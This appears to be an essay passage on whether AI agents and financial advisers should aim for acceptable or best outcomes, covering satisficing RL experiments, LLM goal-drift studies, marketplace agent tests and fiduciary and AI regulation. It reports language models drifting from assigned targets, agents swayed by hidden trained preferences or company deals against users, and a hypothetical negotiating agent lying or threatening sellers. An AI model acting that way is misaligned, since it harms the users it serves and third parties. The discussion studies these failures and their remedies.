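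This is the opposite of what the theory would suggest, since pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer's guarantee applied. A likely reason is the shortage of data. There were only 380 demonstrations for pinball, compared with 3,835 for the hopper, so the top 1% of pinball games was about four games. Carey's agents were also neural networks that only approximated a quantilizer.

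An early project in Heitzig's research programme tried to train agents to reach a target total reward instead of the highest possible one. It adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The simplest version of the new agent aimed, at every step, for a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, such as halfway.

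Aiming halfway at every step turned out to be a poor way to set the total reward. It gives a total halfway between the lowest and highest possible when actions affect only the immediate reward, but it may not when they also affect what happens next. In one small example with a maximum of 20, the average is 5, because the agent has to aim halfway twice to get any reward.

A better version started from a target total and adjusted it after each step, as the agent ordering paving stones does. After some changes to the adjustment rule, it reached its targets reasonably well in a repeated game of choosing between slot machines, but it was unreliable in small grid worlds. A cruder rule, which just subtracted from the target what the agent had already collected, was more stable.

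The difficulty is that an agent aiming at a total of 10 needs accurate estimates, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank the actions correctly, even if all its estimates are far too low. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent took the highest-scoring actions to make up a shortfall that didn't exist. It overshot, and later learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each round to bring the total back down. An agent with a limited target can therefore act like a maximizer for as long as it underestimates its rewards.

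More training helped in some environments. When the project trained the upper and lower estimates separately for a million steps instead of 100,000, the better rule did as well as the crude one. But the better rule still did badly in an empty room where the agent only had to walk to the exit. The results show that the approach is harder to train than maximizing, but they show little about how well it could eventually work, because the project lasted only two months and left little time for tuning.

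### Telling a language model to keep a number in range

Most people who want a milder AI agent will write the target into the instructions of an existing language model rather than train a new one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works by running Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one number close to a target. Random changes pushed the number down by one unit per step on average, and the model could add any amount or nothing. Both models mostly succeeded, including by adding nothing and waiting when the number was too high.

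When each had to manage two independent numbers, both models sometimes kept one under control and drove the other far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then added steadily larger amounts to the second number, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another, its additions grew to as much as 325 units in a single step, and the number ended almost 11,000 units above the target.

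The models were lowering their own score, so this was not reward hacking. They received one point for each unit they added. When a number missed its target by more than ten units, they lost ten points for each unit of the miss. The step that added 325 units earned 325 points and lost about 110,000. The models saw these figures after every step and continued.

In a related task, both models had ten units per step to divide between two totals, and were rewarded for keeping the totals balanced. They tended to put everything into one total. An explicit reminder to balance the totals reduced the problem, but one run with the reminder still ended with totals of 125 and 1,105.

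Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, fall back on a habit of treating more as better, or lose track of one goal when they have two. The experiments don't distinguish between these causes. Removing the record of past answers would be a good test of the first, since the task doesn't require it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to show failures and report no overall failure rates, so the runs show that the failures happen but not how often. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

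The long runs are the most useful part of the design. Many failures appeared only after dozens of correct steps, so models that later failed would have passed a ten-step test. Best-of-n experiments on language models judge one answer at a time, so they can't detect this kind of drift.

A stronger model can hold a goal for much longer. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and Donoway, 2025) gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context got longer, which fits Pihlakas and Kuriakose's first explanation.

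Both studies put the goal in the instructions and did not change the model's training, so they are evidence about asking a language model to stop when a result is good enough. Neither tested a capable model that was trained to pursue no more than that and then left to work for days.

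## What decides among options that are all acceptable?

When several options meet a standard, the choice among them depends on something else. US brokers often chose based on commission. An AI system's choice can depend on the habits of the people it learned from, the order in which offers arrive, the business interests of the company that runs it, or a preference it picked up in training. Designers can choose a better tie-breaker. The law's remedy is a duty of loyalty, which bars advisers from choosing based on their own interests.

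### Ten acceptable funds

Suppose the brokerage sells ten short-term bond funds that all pass every test a careful adviser would apply to savings for a house deposit needed in three years. Nine return 4.5% a year after fees. The tenth has the same risks but returns 4.2%, because it charges an extra 0.3% a year and pays that to the brokerage. A customer with $60,000 in the tenth fund would lose $180 a year to the extra fee.

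An assistant told only to recommend an acceptable fund may recommend any of the ten. If it picks one at random, about a tenth of its customers end up in the fund that pays the fee. If the brokerage programs it to break ties by fee, all of them do. With 10,000 customers, the brokerage then earns $1.8 million a year instead of $180,000, and every customer still holds an acceptable fund.

A reviewer who checks the recommendations one at a time will find no fault with either assistant, because the bias shows only in the totals. A random draw would put about 1,000 of the 10,000 customers into the tenth fund, give or take 60, so even 1,200 would be strong evidence of a tilt. With only 100 customers, getting 12 instead of the expected 10 could easily be chance.

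Human brokers had the same freedom under the suitability standard. A broker could lawfully sell the more expensive of two suitable products and collect the higher commission.

### How brokers used the choice

Commissions influenced brokers' sales of variable annuities, which are retirement contracts whose value depends on investments. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) reports that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, and that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, the legal duty of loyalty and care owed by people trusted to act for others. Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% after the proposal.

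A fall after a proposal could partly reflect other changes in the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, instead used differences between states, since court-made law imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers in only some of them. Their data covered individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out later. They found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or $150 a year on $60,000. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

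The duty could have had these effects by adding compliance costs, so that fewer firms can afford to operate, or by making bad advice in particular more expensive to give. If compliance costs explained everything, a stricter duty might do little more than reduce the number of firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues modelled which firms enter and what advice they give, and concluded that the duty worked in both ways. When they simulated stricter versions of the duty, the quality of advice kept improving.

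Customers could still lose if advisers stopped serving them. The financial industry had warned that the Labor Department's rule would keep brokers from working with people with modest savings. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* quotes Egan as saying that the study found no evidence of this. The Insured Retirement Institute, an annuity trade association, disagreed with the study's conclusion. Annuities are complicated, and customers can easily miss a high charge, so a loyalty duty may have less effect on plain bond funds.

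### What breaks the tie for an AI system

An AI assistant earns no commission, but it can reproduce the choices of advisers who did. If advisers who earned the fee put 40% of their customers into the tenth fund, an assistant that uses their records as its base distribution will do the same, even if the brokerage has since stopped taking the fee.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another vendor sells the same phonograph for $300. The company behind the agent may have a deal with the more expensive vendor, or that vendor may have promised to help end animal cruelty, and training may have made the agent prefer such vendors. Either way, the user pays an acceptable price and may never hear of the cheaper offer.

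When an agent can choose any option that meets a threshold, a very weak preference can determine the choice. Suppose it prefers a vendor that charges $50 more than another, and both prices are under $450. If the agent weighs price, it will choose the preferred vendor only if the preference is worth more than $50. If it only has to stay under $450, a preference worth one cent is enough. Developers therefore have more reason to look for small unintended goals in a satisficer than in an agent that compares prices, and users are less likely to notice them.

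The deploying company can also break ties openly, through its instructions. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models ranked instructions from OpenAI first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then those of the user. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant is instructed to steer customers towards the shop's own products. Under the specification, when a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant can properly decline and offer a similar one from the shop. Desai and Riedl note that such an AI agent would, in the legal sense, be working for the shop and not for the customer. That may be harmless if the customer knows it. It is more awkward for the fund assistant, whose customers think of it as their adviser.

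### Agents that took the first offer

The order in which options arrive can also decide the choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents represented restaurants or contractors. A restaurant customer might want up to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating or live music. A purchase was worth twice its usual price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing if it missed one. If the dishes usually cost $20, paying $18 left the customer $22 better off when every requirement was met and $18 worse off otherwise. The researchers told each shopping agent to maximize the customer's gain by finding the cheapest business that met all the requirements.

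The agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever took the third. GPT-4.1 came closest to choosing evenly when it shopped for contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Although the agents had instructions to maximize, they behaved like Simon's satisficer, and Bansal and colleagues describe this as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

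Taking the first of several equally good offers leaves the customer no worse off, so these rates don't show harm by themselves. The problem is how businesses would respond. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times in GPT-4.1's contractor runs. A restaurant whose customers chose this way would gain more from replying faster than from better food or lower prices.

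In another of their experiments, customers did end up worse off when the agents had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more businesses that are a poor match, and that offers from those businesses may arrive first.

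The order of the search results, unlike the order of the offers, made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it was listed. Search results arrive all at once, whereas offers arrive one by one, so a marketplace might remove much of the bias by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together. This wouldn't help every model, since Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for later offers.

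### Choosing a second criterion

Designers can also break ties deliberately. Heitzig's group, SatisfIA, wants its aspiration-based agents to use their freedom to pick safer plans, judged by general criteria such as how much a plan changes the world. For the ten funds, one such criterion could be how easily the customer can undo the choice. A fund she can sell tomorrow at no charge would then beat one with a penalty for leaving early. Ease of undoing is a good tie-breaker for designers who don't fully trust the score, because it makes their mistakes easier to correct.

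Such a criterion is hard to write. In one of the group's examples, an agent needs 14 apples within a week and can pick or eat up to six a day. Under one criterion, the agent must keep its remaining target near the middle of what is still possible, so it picks six apples on each of the first two days, then two more, and then rests. Under another, it must keep each day's harvest well away from the daily limit. It does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme days, but each produced two of them because it applies only one step ahead. The group therefore proposes measures that cover the whole plan, such as how far the final state of the world is from the starting one.

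An agent with several criteria also needs a way to combine them. If it adds up the scores, a very good result on one criterion can offset a terrible result on another. It could instead apply the criteria in turn, for instance by first discarding every action whose risk is more than a tenth of the way from the lowest available to the highest. SatisfIA also advises against always taking the option that looks safest, since a safety measure can be misspecified like any other score. It favours a random draw weighted towards the safer options. Random selection also means that no vendor can pay to be chosen.

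None of this deals with the commission, because the tenth fund may be as safe and as easy to leave as the other nine, and the brokerage still chooses the criteria.

### Adding loyalty to care

The duty of loyalty restricts the reasons for a choice, so it can apply even among options that all meet the standard of care. Riedl and Desai (2025) illustrate this with two errands in *AI Agents and the Law*. In one, a human agent may spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. A courier charges $95 and the postal service $75. An agent who picks the courier because the mail has been unreliable has probably acted within their authority. In the other, an agent has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the client for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has been disloyal, even though the client has paid no more than the agreed sum.

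Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of training an AI system to be helpful, honest and harmless do not settle which acceptable option it should choose. A helpful agent can buy the $350 phonograph without harming anyone in the sense developers usually mean. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to these aims, and would have agents tell third parties that they are AIs acting for someone.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the duties of loyalty and care into a design procedure. The designer identifies the system's role, the people it serves and their best interests in the context of that role, and combines those interests if it serves several people. Loyalty then means optimizing a proxy for those interests, with no conflicting interest built in. Care requires at least the level of prudence that the profession or setting demands.

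The standard of care also applies to the choice of proxy for what users want. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that harms users by making its service addictive, then defends itself by saying that time spent on the service indicates what they want. A court that knew the research on addiction could find that choice negligent. The fund assistant needs the same check, since it chose the leveraged fund even with no commission at stake. The standard of care has to rule out that fund before the duty of loyalty is used to choose among the rest.

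Loyalty's effect on the choice among the ten funds depends on whether it only forbids the brokerage's interest from influencing that choice or also requires the assistant to seek the best result for the customer.

| How the assistant chooses | Customers in the tenth fund, out of 10,000 | Average cost to a customer per year | Brokerage's fee income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone, highest fee wins | 10,000 | $180 | $1.8 million |
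| Threshold alone, random draw | About 1,000 | $18 | $180,000 |
| Threshold, and the fee may not influence the choice; random draw | About 1,000 | $18 | $180,000 |
| The same, with the fee refunded to customers | About 1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Threshold, then the best return for the customer | None | $0 | $0 |

The two random draws that leave the fee in place have identical results, but without a duty of loyalty, the brokerage can switch to recommending the fund with the highest fee whenever it likes. It could show that the fee has no influence by pretending that another fund pays it, keeping the returns the same, and checking that the recommendations don't change.

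Seeking the best return helps the customers more than a ban on influence, which still leaves 1,000 of them $180 a year worse off for no reason. Nine funds tie for the best return, so seeking it doesn't settle which fund to choose, but picking one of the nine at random costs nobody anything.

### A duty on the developer

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers who invite people to rely on an assistant over weeks or months owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange places these duties on the developer, or on whichever company controls the relevant decisions, because a company can pass a test of its system's recommendations and still have a reason to corrupt the next version.

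On this view, a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she stands to profit from it. Similarly, even if the tenth fund returned 4.6% and was the best of the ten, a brokerage that let the fee shape its assistant's advice would have acted wrongly in recommending it.

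Lange takes an order of remedies from fiduciary law. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, otherwise neutralize it by keeping it away from the decisions that affect users, and stop the activity if that fails too. The brokerage could eliminate its conflict by refunding the fee. It could also drop the fund, but if the fund returned 4.6%, each customer would earn $60 a year less from the next best fund. Refunding the fee is clearly better where the brokerage can afford it.

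The conflict is harder to remove when a developer profits from keeping people engaged. Someone can take away an adviser's commission without changing the advice, but the developer may have trained a commercial assistant partly to increase engagement. Lange distinguishes engagement measures from signals that track real benefit to users, which create no conflict, and from satisfaction ratings, which are a flawed proxy and so raise a question of care first. Ratings become a matter of loyalty if the developer knows they mislead and leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. Proposed safeguards include separate teams for engagement and model behaviour, outside reviews of training, and records of why the company made each decision that affects users.

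Lange objects to profit only when it comes from putting users' interests second. The duties depend on sustained reliance, so they might not cover a single question about a fund, though a brokerage would have its own legal duties.

A duty concerning the developer's interests doesn't directly cover the model that prefers vendors who are kind to animals, because the developer gains nothing from that preference. The duty of care may cover it. Lange holds that a developer who could detect a harmful pattern across many users but doesn't look for one has already failed in that duty. Only the company can see evidence like the totals for the 10,000 fund customers.

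### Does loyalty bring the maximizer back?

Desai and Riedl object to the $350 phonograph because the user "did not get the best deal possible". An agent that must always get the best deal is maximizing the user's interests. Benthall and Shekman explicitly say that a loyal system optimizes, but they acknowledge that optimizing an incomplete proxy can have arbitrarily bad results. A designer who chose a threshold to avoid such results might fear that requiring loyalty would bring back the optimization.

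Lange's version of loyalty mostly avoids the objection because it removes a bad reason for choosing and doesn't require the system to raise any score. However, the customer still makes less money than they could have, as with the random draw among ten funds.

Settling for any acceptable option can lose the customer money. A designer can avoid that loss at little risk by having the agent pick the best of the options that already meet the standard of care. Among ten vetted funds with the same risks, the worst choice costs the customer $180 a year. Maximizing is riskier when the agent can invent options that nobody has vetted. An agent told to negotiate the best price might lie to the seller or threaten to post bad reviews. It is therefore reasonable to ask for the best item on a short, vetted list, but only for an acceptable result when the agent can do almost anything to get it.

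Loyalty to one person can also harm others. Suppose a loyal assistant books tables at five restaurants so that its user can decide on the night, then cancels four at the last minute. Riedl and Desai reply that a user's authority never overrides the law, and Desai and Riedl would keep the existing protections against harm to society. Benthall and Shekman point out that a fiduciary has a limited role and should not collect more data or do more than that role requires. These limits would stop fraud and probably the threats to a seller, but five restaurant bookings are legal and well within a booking assistant's role. To prevent them, designers would have to include consideration for third parties in the standard of care, so that booking five tables would not count as acceptable.

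The people an assistant serves can also compete with one another. If the best of the ten funds has room for only 1,000 new investors, the brokerage can't get the best result for all 10,000 customers. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Benthall and Shekman borrow the duty of impartiality from trust law, which allows unequal treatment unless self-interest or favouritism motivates it. Under that duty, the brokerage could hold a lottery for the 1,000 places or give them to the customers with the least savings, but could not reserve them for the customers who pay it the most in other fees.

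## Which standard have regulators chosen?

Most regulators have set a minimum standard for quality and use the word "best" only in rules about whose interests an adviser serves. The choice is clearest in Australia, where the government had to decide openly between a duty to act in clients' best interests and a duty to give them good advice. It kept the best-interests duty, mainly because of conflicts of interest.

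### Seven steps to a client's best interests

Since July 2013, people who give Australian consumers personal financial advice have had to act in the client's best interests. Personal advice takes the client's circumstances into account, while general advice carries a warning that it doesn't. Personal advice must also be appropriate for the client. The adviser must warn the client if the advice rests on incomplete information, and must put the client's interests first when they conflict with the adviser's own.

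Advisers can prove that they met the best-interests duty by showing that they took seven steps, known as the safe harbour. According to the Australian Treasury's *Quality of Advice Review Final Report* (2022), the adviser must have:

1. identified the client's objectives, finances and needs;
2. identified the subject of the advice and the circumstances relevant to it;
3. made reasonable inquiries to get complete and accurate information;
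4. checked that they had the expertise, and declined to advise if they didn't;
5. investigated products that might meet the client's needs, if it was reasonable to consider recommending one;
6. based every judgement on the client's circumstances;
7. taken any other step that would reasonably be regarded as being in the client's best interests.

The first six steps describe what a careful adviser does, much like the US broker rule's Care Obligation. The seventh nearly restates the whole duty, so an adviser who has completed the other six still can't be sure of being protected.

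In a 2019 case against a subsidiary of the bank Westpac, Justice O'Bryan held that the best-interests duty concerns what advisers do when they prepare advice, and for what purpose, and not the substance of the advice. The duty therefore does not directly require the advice to be in the client's best interests. The separate requirement of appropriate advice does cover the substance, but it is circular because it depends on what would be appropriate if the adviser had met the best-interests duty. An adviser could question the home buyer about her plans, compare several bond funds, record every step and still recommend a mediocre fund.

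### The case for "good" advice

In March 2022 the government appointed Michelle Levy, a financial services lawyer, to find ways to make good advice cheaper and easier to get. Her report, which the government published in February 2023, recommended replacing the existing duties with two new ones.

The first was a duty to give good advice, and it would have covered banks, insurers, pension funds, human advisers and software. The advice would have had to be fit for the client's purpose when given, considering its scope and the client's likely circumstances, and also "in all the circumstances, good". The second was a true fiduciary duty, which would have covered only professional financial advisers, such as those who charge clients a fee. They would have needed the client's informed consent to any conflict of interest, and there would have been no safe harbour.

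Levy argued mainly that the existing law made advice too hard to get. Australia had about 16,000 financial advisers for 25 million people. Many people only want to know whether to pay more off the mortgage or put more into superannuation, the country's compulsory retirement savings. Their bank or fund could tell them, but the law treats every piece of personal advice like a full financial plan. Staff therefore give general advice and suggest seeing an adviser, even when the customer never will. Levy would have widened the definition of personal advice so that more of these conversations fell under the new duty to give good advice, which would have been a higher standard than the one these customers had.

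She also argued that the steps add to the cost of advice. Of the 3,326 advisers who answered the review's survey, 68% relied on the safe harbour, and 63% agreed that the seventh step forced them to do things that were unnecessary or of no value to the client. Some told the review that the written advice they had to give clients often ran to more than 60 pages. Advisers have an interest in lighter rules, and only 23% of those asked replied. But it made sense for advisers to follow the steps, because the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), looked for them when it reviewed advisers' files.

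The evidence that the duty had failed to protect people is more mixed. In 2019, ASIC reviewed 233 files of advice on superannuation. In 51%, the adviser had not shown full compliance with the duty and related obligations, and in 15% there were signs that the client risked some harm. The gap between the two figures supports Levy's view that the rules measure procedure more than quality. But the review did not compare these files with any from before 2013, so it can't show that the duty had no effect. In *Promoting ongoing improvements in financial advice*, ASIC commissioner Kirkland (2024) said that successive reforms had made advice more likely to advance clients' interests, though ASIC still saw devastating failures. Those reforms included a ban on many commissions, which may explain much of that improvement.

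Levy argued that a bank's employee can't serve both the bank and the customer. She drew on Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who led a public inquiry into misconduct by banks and other financial firms. Hayne wanted mortgage brokers to act in borrowers' best interests, because brokers offer to find borrowers a good loan. He did not recommend the same for a bank's own loan officers, whom nobody expects to search the market. Levy thought a single duty for both kinds of adviser had to be weak enough for the bank's employee to meet. The current priority rule lets advisers keep a conflict of interest if they put the client first, but she doubted that people with money at stake can judge whether they are doing so.

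Levy said that "good" did not mean "good enough". Her fiduciary duty was even stricter and would have required an adviser to recommend the product they honestly thought was the best available for the client. The product would not have needed to have the lowest fees or turn out to perform best, but an adviser who could recommend only a few products might have been unable to meet the standard. The US rule for brokers does not require them to recommend the best available product.

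Some of the sharpest criticism came from Levy's own law firm, Allens. Soljo, in *Quality of Advice Review final report*, pointed out that nobody had defined "good". Advisers might respond by investigating everything, bringing back the cost Levy wanted to remove. Soljo also found a gap in the fiduciary duty, which would no longer forbid a conflict of interest once the client consented to it. Without the priority rule, the adviser could then favour an employer's product as long as the advice was good. A court would have had to decide whether good advice could include recommending the brokerage's own bond fund, which is sound but pays slightly less than an equally risky one.

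### "The best, not just good"

Australia's financial services minister, Stephen Jones, rejected the good advice duty in a speech on 7 December 2023, saying that "Australians deserve the best, not just good" (Australian Treasury, *Better advice, better financial outcomes*, 2023). But he accepted much of Levy's diagnosis, saying that simple personal advice was almost impossible to get and that people were turning to Reddit and TikTok instead. He planned to remove all the safe-harbour steps, allow advice on a single topic, and let banks, insurers and superannuation funds employ a new class of adviser with less training.

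The best-interests duty would still apply to all personal advice, including advice from software. Jones stressed that advisers with a conflict of interest would have to put the client ahead of themselves and their employer. *Consumer protection central to financial advice reforms* (2023), by the consumer groups Choice and Super Consumers Australia, calls the duty vital because conflicts of interest have "riddled" the advice sector. ifa reported that Industry Super Australia, which represents several large superannuation funds, had also warned that Levy's proposals would probably lower the quality of advice. The proposals would have eased the duty on its members, which gives the warning some weight, but they would also have eased it on the banks that compete with those members.

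The two plans set similar standards of quality, although Jones's slogan implies that "best" and "good" are different grades. The Australian Treasury's *Delivering Better Financial Outcomes* (2023), which set out Jones's reforms in more detail, required advice to be appropriate and fit for purpose, and fitness for purpose was half of Levy's definition. Jones and Levy differed more over whether the bank's employee should have a legal duty to put the customer first. Jones wanted this duty, but Levy thought nobody in that job could reliably carry it out.

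### Keeping the checklist

A year later the government still planned to remove every step. The Australian Treasury's *Ensuring access to quality and affordable financial advice* describes a duty that would focus on outcomes instead of process. Then two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, collapsed. Almost 12,000 people had put more than $1 billion of retirement savings into them, often after a cold call or an online advertisement led them to a financial adviser.

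In August 2026, Jones's successor, Daniel Mulino, changed course. According to the Australian Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026), the government will keep the duty and the safe harbour and remove only the seventh step, which is the broadest. Professional Planner's *How the protection of a prudential regulator convinced Mulino to revive DBFO* (2026) reports that Mulino wanted some of the flexibility of an outcomes-based duty without losing the benefits of the checklist, particularly after the recent collapses.

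The collapses are weak evidence for the checklist, because they happened while it was in force. Mulino (2026) himself said in *National Press Club address and Q&A* that some of the advice may have breached the existing duty. A better reason to keep the six steps is that honest advisers know what to do and the regulator knows what to check. Dropping the seventh step should make simple advice cheaper, since an adviser who has completed the list can stop. But an adviser who notices a problem the list doesn't cover may have less reason to pursue it.

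The government also narrowed the plan for less-trained advisers. At first, only superannuation funds and life insurers supervised by Australia's prudential regulator will be able to employ them, and banks will not. These advisers can't receive commissions, bonuses or payments based on sales volume, and the government will review the scheme after three years. Mulino told the same publication that their advice would not meet every aspect of the best-interests duty as it applies to comprehensive advice. Australia may therefore end up with a lower standard for simple questions after all, with strict limits on how advisers are paid.

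None of this was law when Mulino announced it. He hoped for legislation early in 2027 but gave no guarantee.

### Britain's test of a better position

Britain had a similar shortage of advice and created a separate service with its own standard. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, estimates in *PS25/22* (2025) that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Free guidance is too general to tell them what to do, and full advice requires a detailed individual assessment. Since 6 April 2026, firms with permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which falls between the two.

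A firm first picks a situation, such as having a lot of savings in cash. It then defines a group of customers in that situation and prepares one suggestion for all of them. Before giving a customer the suggestion, the firm checks that they belong to the group. A&O Shearman's *Cheat sheet* (2025) quotes the rule that the suggestion must be "suitable for an individual in the consumer segment". The firm judges suitability for the group when it designs the suggestion. But it must not give the suggestion to a customer if it knows, or should know, something about them that may make the suggestion unsuitable.

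The firm must also have reasonable grounds to expect that the suggestion will leave the group better off than no support would. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, the FCA chose the phrase "better position" to avoid confusion with the "good outcomes" that its general consumer rules already require. Levy had initially proposed a similar standard, advice "reasonably likely to benefit the client", but dropped it after critics called it too uncertain.

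Suppose the home buyer would otherwise leave her $60,000 in an account that pays 1%. The table compares that account with three of the brokerage's funds.

| Choice | Projected return in a year | Better than no support on projected return? | Suitable for people who need the money in three years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it in the account | $600 | – | – |
| The brokerage's own bond fund | $2,460 | Yes | Yes, if they can accept a small loss |
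| Short-term bond fund | $2,700 | Yes | Yes, if they can accept a small loss |
| Leveraged technology fund | $7,200 | Yes | No |

A firm that looked only at projected returns would find all three funds better than no support, but the suitability rule excludes the leveraged fund. Neither test clearly excludes the brokerage's own bond fund, because the comparison is with no support, not with the fund next to it. Firms may suggest only their own products if they disclose this. The rules generally ban commissions and require fair value, which should discourage the worst steering.

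The suitability test depends on how well the firm defines the group. Firms may not rely on assumptions that matter to suitability, so a brokerage that suggests a stock fund can't assume that everyone in the group will invest for ten years. It would have to make a ten-year investment period a condition of membership. The rules also prohibit groups defined in so much detail that a suggestion would resemble full individual advice. The FCA has in effect limited how closely a firm may fit a suggestion to the customer, so that the cheaper service stays distinct from the expensive one.

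This standard makes sense if many people would otherwise get no help. It is weakest for people who are doing badly on their own, because almost any suggestion would be an improvement. The service is too new for anyone to know whether it leaves customers better off, and the FCA plans to review it within two years.

### Acceptable risk and careful drivers

Rules for AI systems rarely mention anyone's best interests. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must manage risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. Developers make the first judgement, and must test their systems against measures and probability thresholds they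 set in advance. These thresholds work like Simon's aspiration level, except that the people who bear the risk don't choose them.

The same article also requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Read literally, this requires more than an acceptable result. The developer of a credit-scoring system that is already acceptable might find an expensive way to remove another tenth of its errors. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer would weigh the expense against the harm prevented, but "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. The clause does refer to "adequate" design, which gives developers some discretion.

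These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. Article 9 would probably not cover the brokerage's assistant even without a delay, because the Act does not list recommending funds as a high-risk use.

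Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more concrete standard. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without them.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose careful and competent drivers would cause two serious injuries per 100 million miles, real drivers cause five, and a self-driving car causes three. Replacing real drivers with the car would prevent injuries, but the car would fall short of the first aim. The higher standard excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers from the comparison, much as negligence law does. It also delays the car's release, and people will suffer some avoidable injuries while developers improve it. The delay is easier to defend if the first self-driving cars shape public trust in later ones, or if people would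 use the cars for journeys they now make by train.

In 2025 the government said that it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### From reasonable care to disclosure

Colorado chose reasonable care in 2024, then abandoned it before the law took effect. The original Colorado AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Companies that carried out the required assessments and met the Act's other conditions would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Like Australia's safe harbour, this would have turned an open-ended duty into a list of tasks, though the state could still have tried to rebut the presumption.

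The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It removes the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and give them further information if the decision goes against them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

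Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which were also reflected in the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and in the European delay. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Because the old duty never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

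In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires such developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

A disclosure law does not set a level of quality. A Colorado lender could use a poor model and comply with the new law by sending the right notices, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Australia's experience gives reason to doubt that disclosure works. Levy found that clients rarely wanted or read the documents advisers had to give them, and the government is now cutting those documents back. Notices may work better in Colorado if they arrive just after a refusal, when people have a reason to read them, and help people correct mistakes.

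### A rule against optimizing for the firm

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a very different kind of AI rule, for brokers and investment advisers that use technology to optimize, predict or guide investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to check whether such a system took the firm's own interests into account. If this led the firm to place its interests ahead of the investor's, it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. Lange later proposed a similar order of remedies for AI developers.

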